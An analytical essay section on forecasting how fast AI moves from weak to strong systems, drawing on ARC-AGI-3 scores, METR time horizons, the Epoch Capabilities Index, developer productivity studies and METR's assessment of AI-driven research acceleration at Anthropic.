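Machines in the older cases were mostly built for one task. General-purpose models have since passed through some human ranges much faster, and the most striking case is a set of 135 small video games. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, describes the design. Players get no instructions and have to work out both the rules and the goal. The score for each level compares the number of moves the AI used with the number a typical successful human used:

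level score = (human moves / AI moves)²

An AI that needs twice as many moves as the human scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. The foundation caps the credit for beating the human and gives later levels more weight.

When the test came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. ARC Prize's *Results* list scores of 7.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in July, 99.95% for OpenAI's GPT-6 in September, and 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

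Part of that rise comes from a change in test conditions. On the standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it writes down. On an adapted setup, which uses features designed by the model's developer, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from one move to the next. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored about 99.9% on the adapted setup and 62.7% on the standard one. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two scores in the widely quoted jump from 7.8% to 99.9% come from different setups. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Even on the standard setup, scores rose from below 1% to above 60% in about half a year.

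The scoring makes the rise look steeper. In *momom2's Shortform*, momom2 complains that the test is close to a yes-or-no question of whether a model matches good human players. Squaring the ratio pushes the scores of slow solutions towards zero, and the foundation stops a model once it has used five times the human number of moves, so a clumsy solution may earn nothing. But the scoring doesn't seem to be the main reason for the steep rise. Once a leading model understood a game, it usually played about as efficiently as a person, though ARC Prize had expected models to need many more moves. On the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

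The human baseline is also higher than "100% solvable by humans" suggests, because it counts only the people who completed a level, and many did not. The figures for the 25 public games in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* add up to 145 complete solutions in 342 attempts, or 42%. An average person would score well below 100%, so models passed the average person before they reached the top of the scale.

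Earlier tests in the series suggest that machines are crossing the human range faster. The ARC Prize Foundation's first set of puzzles came out in 2019, and the winning program in 2020 solved about 20% of them. By June 2026 a model had reached 98.5%. The two people who tried the original private puzzles scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). On the second set, released in 2025, OpenAI's o3 did not get past 3%, according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*. ARC Prize reported that the best commercial model had reached 37.6% by that December. Models passed 90% the following July. So the rise took up to seven years on the first set, a little over one year on the second, and about half a year on the third.

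This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the foundation designs each new test around what current models can't do. Each rise in scores therefore starts with more capable models than the last. The foundation also believes that developers' training data included puzzles like those in the first two sets. In one check, Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' colour code without having been given it.

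The skills also differ in how much the humans had practised. Top chess players have studied for most of their lives, while the people who set the ARC-AGI-3 baseline saw each game once, and most of the games take only a few minutes. ImageNet, the other quick crossing, also had a human standard that required little training. Machines would plausibly need less time to pass people who have barely practised. But the quick crossings are also recent, when methods were better and budgets much larger, so we can't separate the two explanations using these cases. Time horizons and the Epoch Capabilities Index are more useful because they track many skills on one scale.

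### Feedback, hardware and effort

The best rating of chess programs rose by about 43 points a year from 1957 to 2006, and by about 47 points a year over the next 14 years, when they were already better than any human. The figures come from different rating lists, so the comparison is rough, but passing the best humans seems to have made almost no difference to the pace. Passing them in AI research could make a large difference, because AI systems could help build better AI systems, whereas chess programs did not help anyone write better chess programs. AI Impacts warns that past crossing times are a poorer guide if future progress comes from AI improving itself.

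Crossing times also depend on how quickly computers improve. Early chess programs examined chains of possible moves, and looking one move further ahead multiplied the number of positions to check. As another of Alexander's readers noted, exponential growth in computing power therefore produced a roughly steady increase in how far ahead programs could look. If computing power doubled every two years, the 49 years of the chess crossing contained about 25 doublings. A field in which it doubled every six months would have the same number in about 12 years. Growth in spending and staff matters in a similar way, so forecasters can't apply the calendar times from these cases to AI in general without adjusting for all three.

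A strong system has to surpass people at everything, so the gap closes only when AI surpasses them at the last skill. Computers reached the top human level in draughts in 1994, in chess in 2006 and in Go in 2017. Even if they had taken only a month to pass through the human range in each game, 23 years would have separated draughts from Go. General models improve at many skills at once, which should bring the dates closer together, but a few skills that lag behind could still keep the gap open for years.

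## Benchmark trends and how far they can be extended

METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) have both risen for years, and faster since about 2024. One way to estimate the gap between weak and strong systems is to extend these trends until they reach a strong system. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the AI Futures Project has called METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", and several takeoff forecasts build on the test.

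### How METR computes a time horizon

METR first finds out how long each task in its test takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) used 170 tasks that can all be scored by computer, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, identifying which of four files is a shell script, takes three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and it takes eight hours to make a program for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster. The longest tasks take about 30 hours.

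The researchers hired professionals with an average of about five years' experience, who made over 800 attempts lasting 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average would. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks for which they had no human times.

Each AI model then attempts each task about eight times, and METR counts each attempt as a success or a failure. Finally, the researchers fit a curve to each model's results:

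probability of success = σ(β × (log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is how long the task takes people, *h* is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function, σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)), turns any number into a probability. When *t* equals *h*, the expression in brackets is zero and σ(0) = 1/2, so *h* is the task length at which the fitted probability of success is 50%.

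Suppose a model has a two-hour horizon and β is 0.86, using natural logarithms. The curve predicts success on 80% of 24-minute tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of ten-hour tasks. This slope is typical, since Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and the model's chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which then had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A longer horizon therefore means, in large part, that the model can do more tasks at all.

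### The doubling time

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes, an increase of almost twelve doublings. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon and found that it doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon doubled at nearly the same rate.

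METR trusted the slope of its time-horizon trend more than any single model's horizon, because a set of tasks that happens to be hard for AI lowers every model's horizon without much effect on the slope. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) supports this view. It allows for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, which METR treats as exact, and finds that the doubling time changes by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves are much less certain, since every one would shift by a factor of 2.3 if METR's human testers were systematically faster or slower than typical professionals by as much as individual people differ. The reanalysis could not test for one bias that would affect the slope. If the best people attempted the hardest tasks, METR's times for those tasks are too short, and horizons have grown faster than METR's trend shows.

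The choice of tasks matters more. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the test to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. This changed the doubling times for recent models:

| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (old estimates for the first three models) |
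| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

When METR measured the same models on the new tasks, the time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made progress between them look faster. METR considers the new set better but acknowledges that the trend is somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks.

The latest figures show the same trend. METR updated its chart in November 2026, and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months and a horizon of about one work week for models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At that rate, horizons grow tenfold in a year, compared with a factor of 3.3 at seven months per doubling. *METR Time Horizons*, an earlier post on the same data, included a scenario in which growth fell back to seven-month doublings by the end of 2026,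 but that has not happened so far.

Some of the apparent speed-up may come from how the time a task takes humans relates to its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a flexible curve relating the two and found that it is nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes. A 30-minute task is hardly more difficult for AI than a 2-minute one, so going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4o, released in 2024, had a horizon of about six minutes, which is within this flat range. A trend that starts in 2024 therefore includes some doublings that were relatively easy to achieve. These can't explain why horizons were still doubling every few months long after models had passed 30 minutes.

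Forecasts that extended the older trend have mostly been too low. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes a forecast she made that January, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours. The trend since 2019 implied slightly less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised this to 24 hours in case growth had sped up, and put a 20% chance on anything above about 40. Within weeks METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, and by November the best models had reached roughly 40. A horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, is about two doublings beyond that. Kwa and colleagues had projected that models would reach it between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

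### Why the newest models are hard to measure

The figures for 2026 are also the least certain. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that, and the best models now complete most of the test. METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes even the enlarged January test as nearly saturated, and in May METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

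Longer tasks would help, but calibrating them takes many hours of human work. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest. Sixteen attempts at a single month-long task would use more working hours than all the human attempts behind the original study. Estimating takes less work, but if experts consistently misjudge how long month-long tasks take, the horizon will contain the same error.

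The November update is meant to extend the range. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of public models on abilities relevant to speeding up AI research, and concludes that these abilities are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new tasks include some that should take people far longer than anything in the original test, along with more open-ended work. So the part of the curve covering the longest tasks, which matters most for the gap, has the fewest tasks and the least precise estimates of how long they take people.

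### How the Epoch Capabilities Index is built

The ECI avoids the problem of timing people by leaving people out. It combines 37 benchmarks, by the count in Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, and Epoch AI estimates how difficult each one is from the models' own scores. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different papers. In simplified form:

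expected score = σ(discrimination × (capability − difficulty))

Each model has one capability number. Each benchmark has a difficulty, which is the capability at which a model would score 50%, and a discrimination, which is how sharply scores rise around that point. A computer searches for the set of numbers that best reproduces all the known scores.

Models that took different sets of benchmarks can be placed on one scale if the sets overlap. Suppose old models took tests A and B, while new models took tests B and C. If the new models do much better on B, they must be more capable, and their scores on C then show how much harder C is than B.

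The fit determines only relative positions, so Epoch AI chooses the zero point and the size of a unit by convention. For example, it set the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130. Whatever the convention, the formula implies that a model needs as large a rise in capability to go from 10% to 50% on a benchmark as to go from 50% to 90%.

The best score has risen roughly twice as fast since early 2024 as it did before, which halves the time between two systems a fixed number of points apart. The time horizon also began growing faster at about the same time, so a quirk in either measure is less likely to explain the acceleration. But the two measures are not independent, because both consist mainly of tasks that a computer can check. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding success, has driven much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics,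 where automatic checking is possible. It is harder to use where success is vague or slow to appear. The acceleration may therefore partly reflect progress specific to tasks that can be checked automatically.

The change in 2024 also does not show that more changes will follow. If a new training method raised the slope, it could stay at the new level or fall back once the easiest gains run out. Feedback from AI-assisted research should instead keep raising it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports signs of another rise since late 2025, at least at Anthropic.

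### Extending the line

Suppose a weak system has a time horizon of 16 hours, the longest that METR's January test could measure reliably, and a strong system needs one of 2,000 hours, about one person's working year. The strong system's horizon is 125 times as long, which is about seven doublings (2^7 = 128). The gap is therefore 28 months if the horizon doubles every four months, or 49 months if it doubles every seven.

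Nothing in the method picks out a work-year as the right end point. Other choices give these gaps:

| Horizon of the strong system | Doublings from 16 hours | Gap at 4 months each | Gap at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 14 months | 24 months |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 28 months | 49 months |
| Ten working years | 10.3 | 41 months | 72 months |
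| A forty-year career | 12.3 | 49 months | 86 months |

Because growth is exponential, large disagreements about the end point make only moderate differences to the gap. A forty-year career is 480 times as long as a month, but a time horizon that doubles every four months would grow from one to the other in about three years. The meaning of such long horizons is less clear. Few people work alone on one task for forty years, and projects that take a team decades usually involve other people, new information and changes of plan. METR counts only coherent tasks that can't be split into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't count as a thousand-hour task.

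Requiring higher reliability also widens the gap. If a strong system must succeed 80% of the time, and its 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon, reaching the threshold takes another 2.3 doublings, or nine months at the faster rate. Todd puts Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at 14 hours and its 80% horizon at one hour. With that ratio, the extra time would be about 15 months.

The table also assumes that every doubling takes as long as the last. Todd reports a common argument that doublings should get quicker, even without AI speeding up research. A model that has learned to plan and correct its own mistakes over several weeks has most of what it needs to work for several months, so later doublings may require fewer new skills. A reader of Todd's article objected that people don't develop this way, since a junior programmer who can deliver a large feature in a few weeks can't necessarily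 lead a year-long project. The objection seems right about people, but it shows only that long projects need some further skills, which AI might also acquire quickly.

A small bend in the trend has a large effect on the estimated gap. If the first doubling takes four months and each one after it takes 10% less time than the last, seven doublings take 21 months instead of 28. All later doublings fit within 40 months of the start, so the curve reaches an infinite horizon at that point. If each doubling takes 10% longer than the last, the same seven take 38 months. METR compared an exponential curve with a hyperbolic one, which also reaches infinity at a finite date, and the exponential fitted much better. But that comparison used models released up to March 2025, before most of the fast growth. A single change of slope in 2024 and a curve that keeps bending upwards would both give shorter doubling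 times in recent data, but they would give very different gaps.

### Whether equal steps on the scale are equal in value

Extending the ECI raises a more basic problem. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that we have no measure of AI ability whose units always represent the same amount of improvement, the way one degree Celsius always represents the same increase in temperature. Without such a measure, Lewis argues, claims that AI is improving exponentially or stalling have no firm basis.

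The shape of a trend can depend on the choice of units. Suppose the ECI rises by the same number of points each year. A new index that doubled with every ten points of the ECI would rise exponentially. It would rank the models in the same order and, with a suitable change to the formula, could reproduce the same benchmark scores, so the data can't show which index is the true one.

Despite Lewis's argument, forecasters can still use the trends to estimate when models will pass a particular benchmark or complete a given set of month-long tasks, because those estimates don't require the steps on a scale to be equal. But the argument counts against reading a straight line on the ECI as constant progress towards a strong system. The useful quantity for estimating the gap would be something like how much research an AI can do without help, and ten more ECI points might barely change that at one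 stage and change it greatly at another.

A single score also mixes abilities that advance at different rates. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, separates them:

| Model | ECI | Score on software engineering benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | 167 |

GPT-6 Astra led overall, helped by a record score of 170 in mathematics, while Claude led in the skill that probably matters more for automating AI research. An average can hide a model's weakest skills, which may determine when the gap closes. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. If a necessary skill has a horizon a hundred times shorter than software's and grows at the same rate, it will reach the same horizon 6.6 doublings later, or more than two years later if each doubling takes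 four months.

### From well-specified tasks to real work

METR's tasks come with complete instructions and a clear test of success, which most jobs lack. To test how much this matters, Kwa and colleagues scored the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the model is working. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on more and less messy tasks. This favours extrapolation, because a constant disadvantage delays the strong system without changing the slope of the trend.

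METR also gave models some real programming jobs from its own work. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long on these as the software's maintainers, and the models' success fit the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. So a horizon of 16 hours may correspond to only one to three hours of work by someone who knows the project. The difference probably shrinks on long tasks, since a newcomer who spends a month on a project has time to learn it.

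Records of AI use inside companies suggest a much larger discount. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared 80% horizons for internal work at OpenAI and Google with the horizons that METR's trend would imply for the same models, given their ECI scores. The implied horizons were 33 times as long as those at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. A factor of 33 is five doublings, or 20 months at four months each. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolation predicted. If this is right, the lag is getting longer, and calculations based on METR's slope underestimate the gap.

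The multiples are less reliable than they seem. Naam's benchmark horizons are extrapolated rather than measured, and an 80% threshold is very sensitive to tasks that no one could complete. If more than a fifth of the requests at every length are impossible or too unclear to act on, no model can have an 80% horizon of any length. The internal trend also rests on only a few months of data from one company. Still, the internal records cover the kind of work that AI would have to take over to speed up its own development, so they deserve considerable weight.

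METR's newer tasks give some idea of what is missing. Newsroom America reports that in one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Both tasks depend on judging quality without an answer key. So does choosing which experiment to run, an ability the AI Futures Project requires of its superhuman AI researcher.

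Epoch AI tested models on tasks it does regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards it applies to its staff (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The models had to find the relevant background and use the necessary tools themselves. In October 2026 the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

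A second round in November included their successors. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard for an employee on any task, though two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. In research, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. That last weakness would matter a great deal in an AI meant to improve AI, because it couldn't build on better results that it failed to recognise.

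GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 have nearly the same ECI score, but on Epoch AI's tasks Claude averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. Models with similar ECI scores can therefore differ greatly in how well they do useful work. Claude's result was 17 points above its predecessor's a month earlier, while OpenAI's newer model scored no higher than its old one. Performance on messy work can evidently improve quickly too, but two rounds of testing are far too few to estimate a doubling time.

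## Measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research

Benchmark trends show how fast AI is improving, but not how much of the improvement comes from AI's own help with research. This matters for estimating the gap between weak and strong systems because progress that comes from hiring and spending will slow when companies can no longer increase either so quickly, whereas AI's help should grow as AI improves. To measure that help, some researchers compare how quickly people work with and without AI. Others check whether a company's models are improving faster than they used to, then try to work out why.

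### Developers in trials and surveys

The most reliable way to measure labour uplift is a randomised trial. METR ran one with experienced open-source developers between February and June 2025. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI tools on and forbade the tools on the rest. The tools slowed the developers down by about 20%, according to *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush et al., 2026). The developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

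METR began a second trial in August 2025, with more developers and newer tools. A growing number of developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and any such trial will now face the same problem. The people who refuse are probably the ones AI helps most. For example, if AI triples the speed of five developers and does nothing for five others, and the first five refuse to take part, the trial will measure no speedup.

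METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which changed who took part, and it could not reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once. Becker and colleagues concluded that the new data were weak evidence about the current effect of AI tools. Refusals probably make the measured speed-up too small, so the trial is not good evidence that AI's help has stayed small.

Surveys of AI companies' staff give much higher figures. On the forum LessWrong, wunan quotes a summary of an Anthropic system card, the document a company publishes about a new model. In it, heavy users of AI at the company reported a median uplift of 2 and a mean above 3. For Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, staff reported about 4. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the average answer in informal polls on the company's Slack was about 12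 for its most capable internal model.

Few outsiders accepted these figures without question. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked what question the staff had answered and how long they had spent on it. It also asked Anthropic to give its own view of the uplift or say that the survey meant little. In May, METR (2026) made similar criticisms of a survey in Anthropic's February risk report, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's earlier work had shown that people judge their own speed badly.

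That misjudgement explains part of the disagreement between trials and surveys, and better tools probably explain another part. The two also measure different things. A trial compares how long people take to do tasks they would have done anyway, while survey answers can include work that nobody would have done without AI. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more. The extra experiments have some value, but probably less on average than the ones people would have run anyway, so a researcher who runs twelve times as many experiments has not done twelve times as much useful research.

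Counting code can also overstate how much AI speeds up research. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. But AI often writes more lines to do the same job, and people ask it for code they wouldn't have bothered to write themselves.

The rise in the survey figures, from 2 to about 4 to about 12, is harder to dismiss than any one of them, because a sixfold rise would still be real if staff always exaggerated by the same factor. But the questions and the people answering them also changed, so the three figures are too weak a basis for estimating a growth rate. They support only the conclusion that AI now helps Anthropic's researchers far more than it helped METR's developers in early 2025.

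### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In 2026, METR first measured progress inside Anthropic, then asked how much of it came from AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI.

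The data covered models that Anthropic had not released, though Brinsa notes that METR neither asked for nor received access to them. METR dated each model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it. This matters for measuring acceleration because a model can help build its successor for months before its public release, or without ever being released.

METR took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly to analyse data. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

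Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. AP (2026) described this as twice the pace of a year earlier, but the comparison is with the average over those nineteen months. METR's judgement also drew on evidence it could not publish. The public part rests mainly on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

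| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025, as a multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised the team |
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| AECI, with models from all developers included | 1.4 |

Anthropic progressed at 1.9 times the earlier rate, making nearly two years' worth of progress at that rate in one year. The confidence interval understates the uncertainty. According to Brinsa, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score and not the choice of which models to include in the fit. METR got the wider range, from 1.1 to 2.9, by changing its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. This illustrates Lewis's point that nobody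 has a scale whose steps are known to be equal. The size of a model's step from moderately hard tasks to very hard ones depends on how far apart the analyst places them.

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The analysis of Anthropic alone may have understated how well the company's earlier models did, making the later rise look too steep. The acceleration would then be smaller than 1.9. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, so that comparing them with other companies' models hides some of their real improvement. In that case, 1.4 would be too low.

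Even so, the result surprised people who had followed the subject closely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 that year, and that METR's own team had not expected much acceleration. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.)

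### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

The pace of AI progress is easier to measure than to explain. METR was confident that training compute had not begun to grow faster, which rules out the simplest explanation. It thought causes other than AI probably played a large part in the speedup in late 2025, but guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the increase, perhaps about 80%. Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's share, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

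If the guess is right that AI supplies 80% of the increase in Anthropic's pace, the progress multiplier depends on how much the pace has risen. If it has doubled, Anthropic would still be advancing at 1.2 times its old rate without AI, so the multiplier is 2 / 1.2, or about 1.7, rather than 2. If the pace has risen only to 1.3 times the old rate, the multiplier is about 1.2, and if it has tripled, about 2.1. These figures ignore whatever AI was already contributing before October 2025, so the true multipliers would be somewhat higher.

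AI was still mostly a tool for human researchers. METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although staff described "signs of life" suggesting that this might come soon. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Readers can't judge how carefully METR looked for one, because Anthropic redacted the details.

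The redactions are the main weakness of the assessment. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress and forecasts, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR listed what it could not show. The removed evidence was probably not decisive, since METR states that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain. The 80% is therefore an informed opinion from people who saw far more than anyone else outside the company, but nobody else can check how they reached it.

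There is some reason to trust METR's judgement over Anthropic's public statements. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Claude was by then writing a large majority of the code added to the company's main products and systems. The private version of the risk report was less definite. Brinsa reports that its central estimate was just below two, and that the company thought this more likely too high than too low but still considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

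The difference between 1.97 and 2 is not statistically meaningful, but Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at 2. The threshold is met when the company observes or expects capabilities to advance twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, if AI is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed this threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote in a securities filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra interprets METR's assessment to mean that the company had already met it.

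### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

If AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress, it must be helping researchers by much more than a factor of two, and Cotra works out how much more. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

Cotra starts from effective compute. Suppose it used to grow by one order of magnitude a year, half from computing power and half from algorithms. If that pace doubles, it grows by two orders of magnitude a year. Computing power still contributes only half an order of magnitude, so algorithms have to contribute one and a half, three times as much as before. If algorithms had been responsible for two thirds of the earlier growth, they would need to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra widens this to between 2 and 3 times, because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

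Better algorithms need experiments as well as researchers, and experiments need chips. Cotra uses a very simple model in which the two matter equally:

rate of algorithmic progress ∝ labour^½ × experiment compute^½

Economists call this form Cobb-Douglas. If experiment compute is no larger than it would have been anyway, doubling the rate takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times, which gives her a labour uplift of 4 to 9.

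The last step accounts for good ideas getting harder to find. Before AI helped much, companies kept up a steady pace by hiring more people and buying more chips each year. At twice the pace, they use up the easier ideas sooner, while their staff grows only as fast as before. If, ignoring chips, the old pace required 50% more labour each year, then making two years of progress in one would require 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times the labour by the end of that year. Hiring would still supply a factor of 1.5, so the uplift from AI would have to grow by half during the year just to maintain the new pace. An uplift of 6.5, the middle of Cotra's range, would have to rise to almost 10.

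Cotra herself estimates that AI currently speeds up researchers by a factor of about 10, though she stresses that it could be substantially more or less. She compares this to living in a bubble where ten days pass for every day outside, so that a researcher thinks, reads and types ten times as fast. This is a larger gain than having the output of a team of ten, because ten people have to explain things to each other and rarely get ten times as much done per hour as one.

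She notes that this fits the Slack polls, in which staff reported an uplift of about 12. The agreement is less impressive than it looks. METR itself treats the polls as very loose evidence, and Cotra's calculation could have produced a wide range of answers. Her first two steps give these results for different progress multipliers:

| Progress multiplier | Labour uplift if algorithms had supplied half of progress | Labour uplift if algorithms had supplied two thirds |
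|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 1.7 | 5.8 | 4.2 |
| 2.0 | 9.0 | 6.3 |
| 3.0 | 25 | 16 |

The result also depends on the exponents. If labour counted for 40% of research progress instead of half, tripling the rate of algorithmic progress would take almost sixteen times the labour. At 60%, it would take about six times the labour. The calculation shows that an uplift well above 2 is compatible with a progress multiplier below 2, so staff who feel several times faster may be right. But it can't confirm the multiplier, because the multiplier is one of its inputs.

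### What compounding would imply

Cotra's conclusion about the gap is dramatic. If the acceleration compounds, she writes, a "naive extrapolation" implies superintelligence within a year.Whether that follows depends mostly on how much progress it takes to double the multiplier again. Suppose the multiplier is 2 today, and the strong system lies ten years of progress away at the old pace:

| What happens to the multiplier | Time to the strong system |
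|---|---|
| Stays at 2 | 60 months |
| Doubles with every 3 years of progress | 23 months |
| Doubles with every 2 years of progress | 17 months |
| Doubles with every year of progress | 9 months |

Finishing within twelve months would require the multiplier to double about once per 1.4 years' worth of progress. Because the pace would rise along the way, the next doubling would have to come in about half a calendar year. A starting multiplier of 1.7 instead of 2 would make every time in the table about 18% longer, a small difference compared with that between the top and bottom rows.

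METR's main result provides little evidence about which row is right, because it only compares the average pace before October 2025 with the average pace since. If the pace has doubled and will stay at that level, the top row is right. If instead AI's help grew from almost nothing during the year since October 2025, while Anthropic made about two years of progress, one of the lower rows is more plausible. So the important evidence is about what caused the change and whether the pace is still rising.

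### A late gain from reinforcement learning

The most interesting alternative to METR's explanation is that Anthropic got a speed-up later than its main rival did. nostalgebraist (2024) makes this argument in response to METR's assessment, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of notes begun that year.

The frontier on the Epoch Capabilities Index (the best score by any company) began rising about twice as fast in the second half of 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. Developers train these models with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. According to nostalgebraist, the change came from OpenAI's models alone. OpenAI sped up, overtook the others and stayed in front, so for a while its trend almost matched the frontier. Anthropic's trend didn't change until late 2025, when its slope also looks to have suddenly doubled, with roughly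 straight lines before and after.

Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough. If reinforcement learning doubled OpenAI's pace, nostalgebraist argues, it could also explain Anthropic's later doubling. Each company has doubled its speed once, so the two doublings do not combine to make the frontier four times as fast as the original trend.

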